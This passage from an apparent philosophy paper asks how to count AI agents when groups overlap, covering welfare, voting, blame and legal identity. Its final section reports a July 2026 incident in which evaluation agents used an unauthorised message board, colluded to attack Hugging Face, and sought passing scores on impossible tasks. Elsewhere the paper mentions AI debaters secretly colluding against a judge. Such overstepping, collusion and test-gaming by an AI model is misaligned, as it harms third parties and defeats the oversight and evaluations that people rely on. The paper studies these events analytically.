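*The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered* discusses this assumption. Francescotti has argued that overlapping thinkers must have separate thoughts, because one thinker's having a thought is different from another's having it. The paper suggests that this argument may divide mental states more finely than necessary, and offers a different one. In its example, surgeons move the two halves of Tom's brain into two empty skulls while he stays conscious and keeps thinking that grass is green. Afterwards there are two people, both still thinking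 it. Nothing interrupted the thought, so it seems wrong to say that it ended. It can't have become both of the later thoughts, because those are distinct, and choosing one would be arbitrary. The paper concludes that it is best to say there were two thoughts all along.

If that is right, the number of thoughts someone has now can depend on whether a surgeon divides her brain later, which is hard to accept. The argument also has less force for swarms. If an engineer copies the message board and starts a second swarm from the copy, there is normally an original, whose goal carries on, and a copy, whose goal begins when the engineer makes it. We have no reason to think the board contained two goals before then. The same is true of the 5,036 groups, whose goal is a single entry that they all use.

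### Welfare

Suppose the servers fail and the swarm never finishes its report. If frustrated goals are bad for the agents that have them, which is debatable for software, counting every candidate as an agent gives 5,036 bad outcomes. Adding one more interchangeable worker would raise the number of candidates to 21,700, making the same failure more than four times as bad. A swarm of twenty that needed all its members would contain only one candidate, so its failure would count for almost nothing in comparison, even though it had the same goal. This is Simon's surface-area problem in a more extreme form. If we count the shared goal once, all three failures are equally bad.

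The rule also has to avoid counting too few bad outcomes. Suppose the two orchestrators that share eighteen workers both lose their work. Their groups overlap by 90 per cent, but the rule counts two losses because the orchestrators have different goals. Unger discusses a similar case for persons, that of split-brain patients, who have had the main connection between the two halves of the brain cut. In his simplified example, a patient feels a cube with one hand and a sphere with the other, and each hand writes down only what it felt. If there are two experiencers, they share a brain stem but not these experiences, so the rule counts two experiences.

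The hardest case for the rule is a single pain that two otherwise separate people share, perhaps through some future connection between their brains. The rule seems to count it once, although two people are suffering. Some philosophers reply that much of a pain's badness comes from its effects on the rest of a person's mental life, such as fear and spoiled plans, which the two people don't share. This seems right for most pains but less convincing for a brief pain that both people forget immediately. The groups in the swarm don't raise this difficulty, because a group that lacks worker 7 has no separate mental life for the loss to affect.

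Personites show another limit of the rule. The rule can stop us from counting the misery of the training year thousands of times, but a personite's complaint is that it got nothing in return for that misery, and this would be just as true if there were only one personite.

### Votes and shares

Suppose several swarms vote on how to divide time on a data centre. If every candidate group counts as an agent with a vote, a swarm with twenty interchangeable workers has 21,700 votes and one with nineteen has 5,036. Few people would accept this, and owners would add unneeded workers to gain votes. Under the rule, each swarm has one vote, because its orchestrator casts a single ballot for all its groups.

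A similar thing happens with payments. If each of the 5,036 groups received an equal share of a fee and split that share equally among its members, the orchestrator would get about 6.2 per cent of the total and each worker about 4.9 per cent. The orchestrator would get more only because it belongs to every group, regardless of the value of its work.

The rule doesn't stop an owner from gaining votes by making copies. An owner could start fifty separate swarms, each with its own board and ballot, and they would get fifty votes under the rule. Those swarms don't overlap, so this isn't the problem of the many. The data centre could prevent such copying by giving each owner a fixed number of votes. We can use the rule to decide whether two ballots are the same ballot, but not to decide who should have one.

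### Blame

Suppose the orchestrator approves a plan that harms someone. All 5,036 groups approved it, so we might conclude that there is 5,036 times as much wrongdoing as we thought. Or we might divide the blame among them, so that each is hardly to blame at all. Unger raises a similar worry about his own essay, that each of the overlapping thinkers would be "just barely responsible" for writing it.

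The rule counts one wrong because the 5,036 groups made one decision between them, and none of them could have refused while the others went ahead. We should count decisions, not the harm they cause. If ten thieves steal a painting together, there is one theft, but we can blame all ten fully because each decided to take part and could have refused. Punishment should also be counted by decision. Fining each group £1,000 would take £5,036,000 from the same owner for a single decision.

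Accepting all the candidates has one advantage when the other nineteen hide a harmful plan from worker 7. A maximality rule based only on size makes it awkward to blame the nineteen, but someone who accepts every candidate can say that the nineteen are an agent and made this decision. The twenty are also an agent, but they did not make it. This approach counts one decision and assigns it to the groups that shared it.

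### What changes if the extras are only agents\*?

Most of these problems remain if we say that the whole swarm is the only agent and that the other 5,035 groups are merely agents\*. Merricks objected that such a change of words doesn't remove the extra conscious beings, and the objection applies to moral questions too. Cutter (2024), in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, argues that most ways of avoiding many conscious subjects still leave many things in a state very like consciousness, with similar moral importance.

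If agents\* also have whatever makes it wrong to harm an agent, such as goals or experiences, they have the same moral claims whether we call them agents or agents\*. We would still need the rule about shared states to avoid counting those claims thousands of times.

An agent\* meets every condition for being an agent except, possibly, the one about larger groups. So calling something an agent\* rather than an agent makes a moral difference only if that condition matters morally in itself. Suppose nineteen workers together form one agent, and an engineer destroys their findings. This is one wrong. If worker 7 had joined them a minute earlier, the agent would have been the group of twenty, and destroying the same findings would again have been one wrong. So a maximality condition can give the right total. But it also implies that the nineteen would have lost their claim when worker 7 arrived,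 although they would have had the same findings and needed them just as much. Counting the shared loss once gives the same total without this implication.

The two approaches give different totals if the nineteen also have a project of their own that worker 7 knows nothing about, and the engineer destroys that project as well. Under a maximality condition based on size, the nineteen are not an agent, so the second loss doesn't count. Counting each goal once gives two losses, one for the twenty and one for the nineteen.

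## How do current methods for counting AI agents handle overlapping groups?

People who investigate or regulate AI systems need a way to count agents from evidence. Researchers have proposed judging whether a group is an agent by how well we can predict it as one, how closely its members coordinate, whether they share goals, and who has registered them. The inventors of these methods did not design them for the running example's 5,036 groups, so applying them to those groups goes beyond what the inventors claimed.

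### Predicting a group as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* counts a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. The members need not share intentions or even know that they form a group.

The paper makes this exact with causal games. A causal game is a diagram of a situation in which several parties make decisions. Its nodes represent the decisions, chance events and payoffs, and its arrows show what affects what. A further layer shows how each party's strategy would change if the circumstances or the other parties' strategies changed. A party is an agent with a certain goal if its strategy is always among the best ways to achieve that goal in the circumstances. By this definition, a stone is an agent whose goal is satisfied whatever happens, so the paper requires a "non-trivial" agent's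 behaviour to vary with the circumstances.

An abstraction is a simpler diagram of the same situation, in which one node can stand for several nodes of the detailed diagram. It is valid only if the two diagrams give matching results for every change to the detailed diagram that we know how to translate into the simple one. If a valid abstraction replaces a group with one decision-maker, and that decision-maker is an agent, then the group is a collective agent.

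The paper's first example is the actor-critic method, a common way to train AI systems by reward. The actor chooses whatever action the critic rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. For a one-step version, the paper proves that a diagram with a single decision-maker that aims directly at the reward is a valid abstraction, so the pair has a goal that neither the actor nor the critic has alone.

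### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

The paper's second example is a simulation of five countries that vote on how much to pollute. They have 1,000 citizens between them, from 99 in the smallest country to 412 in the largest. Each citizen's payoff is

a q − b q² − d Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The first two terms are the benefit of polluting, which grows more slowly as q rises, and the last term is the harm from everyone's pollution. The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens. A tax on pollution lowers a, by different amounts for different people, and the aim is to predict how much each country then pollutes.

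Every citizen is a player in the detailed model, while the simple model has only five players, the countries, each with one payoff, A q − B q² − D Q². A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of taxes how changes to the citizens translate into changes to the countries' payoffs, and the researchers tested it on 500 new sets. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the taxes and always predicts the original pollution levels. The table shows errors summed across the five countries and averaged over the tests.

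| Voting method | How a country decides | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | It chooses the level with the greatest total benefit and uses payments to encourage honest votes | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | It takes the middle vote | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One citizen, picked by chance, decides | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

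The VCG result was predictable, because adding up the citizens' payoffs gives a formula of exactly the same form as the country's. Such a country therefore behaves like one agent, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median result is more informative, because the middle vote was not guaranteed to behave like a single agent's choice. With a random dictator, only the dictator's tax matters, and the network has no information about who that will be.

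### Leaving out one citizen

The definition of an abstraction requires that no part of the detailed diagram belongs to two nodes of the simple one. A single diagram therefore can't show both the swarm of twenty and the nineteen workers other than worker 7 as agents. This prevents overcounting only within a diagram. The definition also allows one diagram in which the twenty are the agent and another in which the nineteen are the agent and worker 7 is a separate party, and it gives no basis for choosing between them.

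The rule also doesn't prevent agents from sharing a member. The nodes stand for decisions, so if the verifier checks both rival bids, we can divide its work into two decisions and assign one to each bidder.

The obvious way to choose between rival diagrams is by their accuracy. The paper doesn't test a country with one citizen left out, but we can estimate the result for VCG voting from its numbers. In equilibrium, a country's pollution is

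q = A/(2B) − (D/B) Q.

Under VCG voting, A and B are the sums of the citizens' a and b. B is about 10 in every country, and the tax lowers a citizen's a by at most 0.1, so ignoring one citizen's tax changes the prediction by at most about 0.1/20 = 0.005. The simple model's average error was already 0.005 to 0.022, depending on the country, and the baseline's was 0.138 to 0.468. A model that treats the country minus one citizen as the agent would therefore predict almost as well as the simple model, and much better than the baseline.

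We can leave out many more citizens, because citizens of the same country received similar taxes in the simulation. Leaving out half of the largest country's citizens, and assuming that their average tax matched the other half's, would typically add an error of only about 0.01. There are more than 10¹²² ways to choose that half, so accuracy is a poor guide to who belongs to a group of similar members, such as the workers in the running example.

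We could insist on the most accurate model, however small its advantage. This favours the whole country over its large parts, because every citizen's tax has some effect. But it doesn't exclude bystanders. If we added a thousand people whose taxes make no difference, the best network would predict exactly as well as before. Preferring the smallest group that predicts well enough would exclude the bystanders, but it would also exclude many citizens. The paper says the right way to measure approximate agreement between two models depends on the context, so it doesn't set a standard that would settle this.

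A country with a permanent dictator would behave exactly like one agent, but so would the dictator alone and any group that includes the dictator. Similarly, if the orchestrator makes all the decisions in a swarm, we can't use the prediction test to determine whether the agent is the orchestrator, the whole swarm or one of the other 5,035 groups.

The paper also proves that, roughly, a group is not a non-trivial agent if each member follows a fixed policy that nothing else in the model can change and the simple model keeps all the information that the group acts on. This result could exclude a collection of programs that each run through a fixed script. It doesn't separate the nineteen from the twenty, because both contain members that adjust to what happens.

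The paper's appendix discusses language-model agents but reports no experiments with them. It suggests using the framework to check for collusion in debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. If the debaters secretly cooperated towards some other goal, the judge could no longer rely on them to expose each other's mistakes. A debate with two participants suits the framework well because it has only one group of two to test. The difficulty of choosing between almost identical groups arises only in larger systems.

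### Measuring coordination

We can also measure coordination among a group's members rather than look for a goal. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten AI agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to respond differently.

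Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. Suppose you win a prize if two coins land the same way up. Seeing one coin tells you nothing about whether you have won, but seeing both settles it. One of the tests calculates

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)],

where V is the group's error, X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate contributions can explain.

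The results depended on the agents' instructions. Groups with plain instructions showed strong synergy over time but little alignment. When each agent had a persona, with a name, an occupation and personality traits, the agents developed stable differences. When Riedl also told them to think about what the other agents might do, their differences complemented each other in reaching the target. Riedl concludes that the right prompts can turn an aggregate into an integrated collective. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reviews the experiment and recommends tests of this kind whenever someone claims that a group of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts.

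These tests could help distinguish a swarm from twenty unconnected conversations with a chatbot, but they are less useful for choosing between a swarm and its large parts. Riedl calculates some scores for every pair or every triple of agents and reports the median, which describes the group as a whole but doesn't identify its members. He comes closest to our question when he tests whether three agents together predict the group's next error better than the best two of them do. We could similarly test whether twenty agents predict it better than the best nineteen.

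Testing larger groups would require much more data. Riedl sorts each guess into one of two categories, so three agents can produce 8 combinations and twenty can produce 1,048,576, far more than the number of rounds in any game. Riedl limits the tests to pairs and triples partly because estimates from small samples are unreliable.

The formula above avoids this difficulty because it evaluates the agents one at a time, but if several agents provide the same information, it subtracts that information several times. S can therefore be negative even when there is synergy. A swarm of interchangeable workers that often make the same discoveries might score badly, even though it works well and can easily replace a lost worker.

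The rules of the guessing game also determine who belongs to the group, because the feedback depends on the sum of all ten numbers. Many swarms have no such rules. For example, if a report depends on whatever the workers happen to find, the task doesn't settle whether worker 7 is a member.

### Sorting AI systems by their goals

Arbel and colleagues approach the question from the law. In their hypothetical, two FBI agents visit the owner of the home assistant with seventeen copies three months later, because the home network has been using nearby access points, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. The copies had worked with AI agents from several other companies, some of which no longer exist. An agent with the assistant's name had approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

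The authors distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might need to know. Thin identity links each AI action to a responsible person or company. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that caused the harm. The authors think the law needs both, because owners can't foresee or supervise everything their AI agents do.

Overlapping groups make no difference to thin identity, because if one user started the swarm, all 5,036 groups lead back to that user. The overlap does matter for thick identity, which requires us to say which group the penalty should affect.

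The paper illustrates why this matters with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law needs to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to penalise both, as if they were one agent. The right way to count therefore depends on how the twins' goals are related.

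By this standard, the nineteen and the twenty are not two agents, because they share one goal and any penalty that makes the report harder to finish affects both equally. The method also gives a reason to favour the twenty. Sorting AI agents by goal puts each one in a single class with all the others that share its goal. Worker 7 has the same goal as the other nineteen, so the class contains all twenty. A maximality rule would give the same result for groups with the same goals, but by comparing groups rather than sorting their members.

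However, two AI agents can share one goal and not another. In the paper's example, one copy of an assistant has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. Both want their user to travel, so whether they are allies or rivals depends on how precisely we describe their goals. Goals can also refer to the agent that has them. An AI agent may want the user to get help from anyone, or it may want to be the one that helps. If each worker in the swarm wants to finish the report *itself*, the twenty workers have twenty different goals and do not form a collective agent.

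Sorting by goals may also put too many AI agents together. Twenty copies of a chatbot that have never been in contact may all want to be helpful, but this doesn't make them a collective agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives an example of the difference between sharing a goal and acting as one agent. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. They have the same goal, but they can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair therefore doesn't count as one agent unless each member chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt.

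Arbel and colleagues adopt a principle about persons from John Locke's followers: mental states belong to one thinker if they are disposed to interact with each other, and with no other states, in the way that mental states typically do. This excludes the unconnected chatbots, whose states don't interact at all. It also excludes the nineteen, because their plans and findings interact with worker 7's as much as with one another's. The principle comes close to selecting the whole swarm without using size as a criterion. But it relies on a clear distinction between the interaction typical of mental states and other kinds. The orchestrator's plan also changes when the user answers a question, and we wouldn't normally say that the user's beliefs are part of the swarm's mind.

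The authors concede that it is very difficult to find separate bundles of beliefs and desires in a swarm. They count this among six obstacles to identifying AI agents. The others are that:

- AI agents from different companies can work together closely;
- engineers can gradually replace an agent's model, instructions and memories;
- some instances last only for moments and others for years;
- a copy can inherit all or only part of the original's record;
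- nobody can reliably read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, so we have to infer them from its behaviour.

Better tools for inspecting AI systems would help with the last of these, but they wouldn't settle whether the nineteen are an agent, because they would only confirm that the nineteen and the twenty have the same goal.

### Registration and the A-corp

The proposed A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run, avoids the question. It has a digital certificate, and one or more AI systems hold the master key, which lets them spend the A-corp's money and make contracts in its name. They can also issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. The assistant in the story might allow one copy to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Whoever deals with the A-corp checks that the token is genuine and covers the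 action, much as an office messaging system checks an employee's login.

The certificate replaces a vague boundary with a sharp one. If an AI system uses the certificate, its action is legally the A-corp's, and the owner can't argue that a junior subagent exceeded its authority. If no one uses it, the A-corp has legally done nothing. Each use also leaves a record, so investigators can find out which token authorised a payment and who issued it.

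Suppose a user registers the running example's swarm as one A-corp. The A-corp is a legal person on whose behalf the groups act, so it is not identical to the twenty agents or to any of the other groups. It continues to exist if an engineer shuts down worker 7 or starts five more workers. The 5,036 groups share one certificate and one bank account.

The sharp boundary may still be in the wrong place, because an owner could register each worker separately or register three unrelated swarms together. The paper argues that fees and administrative costs will discourage unnecessary registrations, and that large companies don't create millions of subsidiaries to deal with their customers. It also predicts that A-corps will develop coherent goals over time, because the holders of a master key have a strong incentive to share it only with AI systems that have the same goals. Anyone else could waste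 the money. On this view, A-corps that choose badly will run out of money for computing power, and the well-organised ones will survive.

This argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. It also describes the long run, while a court has to deal with the A-corps in front of it, including those about to fail. The proposal also allows that one A-corp may contain several clusters of AI systems that we could also call agents. The record of tokens would help a court identify which cluster had made a harmful plan, but it only shows who had permission to act, and a worker can contribute to a plan without using its token.

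Registration also misses groups that form without anyone's approval. The authors think voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal requirements. But even if every AI agent had to belong to an A-corp, members of different A-corps could still cooperate secretly, and their group would have no certificate.

### The July 2026 case

In July 2026, OpenAI started an evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined the incident at OpenAI's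 offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. It had to rely heavily on AI systems to analyse the records, and its data lacked a small fraction of the messages.

Several groups in the records might be collective agents, including everyone who used the board and the 700 or so agents that joined the attack. Some agents formed teams with others given the same task. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed work on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that originated with this coordinator. There were also other, less important boards.

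Including nearly complete groups adds many more candidates. If there were exactly 700 attackers, 700 groups would lack one of them and 244,650 would lack two. No investigator would report these groups, and none of the methods requires counting them separately, but the reasons for leaving them out differ by method.

Treating the attackers as one agent would explain some of what happened. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. But METR found that they joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, so a model with hundreds of separate agents might predict this equally well.

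To choose between the two models, we would have to intervene, for example by removing a coordinator to see whether others took over. The incident doesn't provide a clean test, because the main coordinators' runs ended around 12 July and activity fell sharply, but many other agents' runs ended at the same time. In any case, a model of 699 attackers would have predicted the same things as a model of 700. Riedl's tests would also be hard to apply, because agents came and went and there was no single measure of the group's success like the error in the guessing game.

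The evidence about goals is mixed. Many agents had impossible tasks and shared the aim of getting a passing score anyway. Some risked failing their own task to get information that would help the others, like the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. But recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, arguing that these agents had nothing to lose, which suggests that the agents still cared about their own scores. Conflicts also broke out on the board. Sorting by goals would probably give one large coalition for the shared project, smaller teams inside it, and about 1,200 individual agents that also had their own tasks.

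Thin identity is straightforward here, because OpenAI was running all the agents. Registration would have given a definite number of A-corps, but that number would have depended on a decision made before the evaluation started. OpenAI could have registered all its agents together, giving one A-corp, or each agent separately, giving tens of thousands. Neither option would have counted the 700 agents as a group, which they became only after they had found each other.

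The case also differs from the running example, where the swarm's orchestrator makes a single decision that all the groups share. The agents in July came across the board at different times, and each reasoned for itself about whether to take part. METR's records contain examples of this reasoning, including from agents that recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. There were therefore hundreds of decisions to join, and we can count those without first settling whether the attackers were a collective agent.
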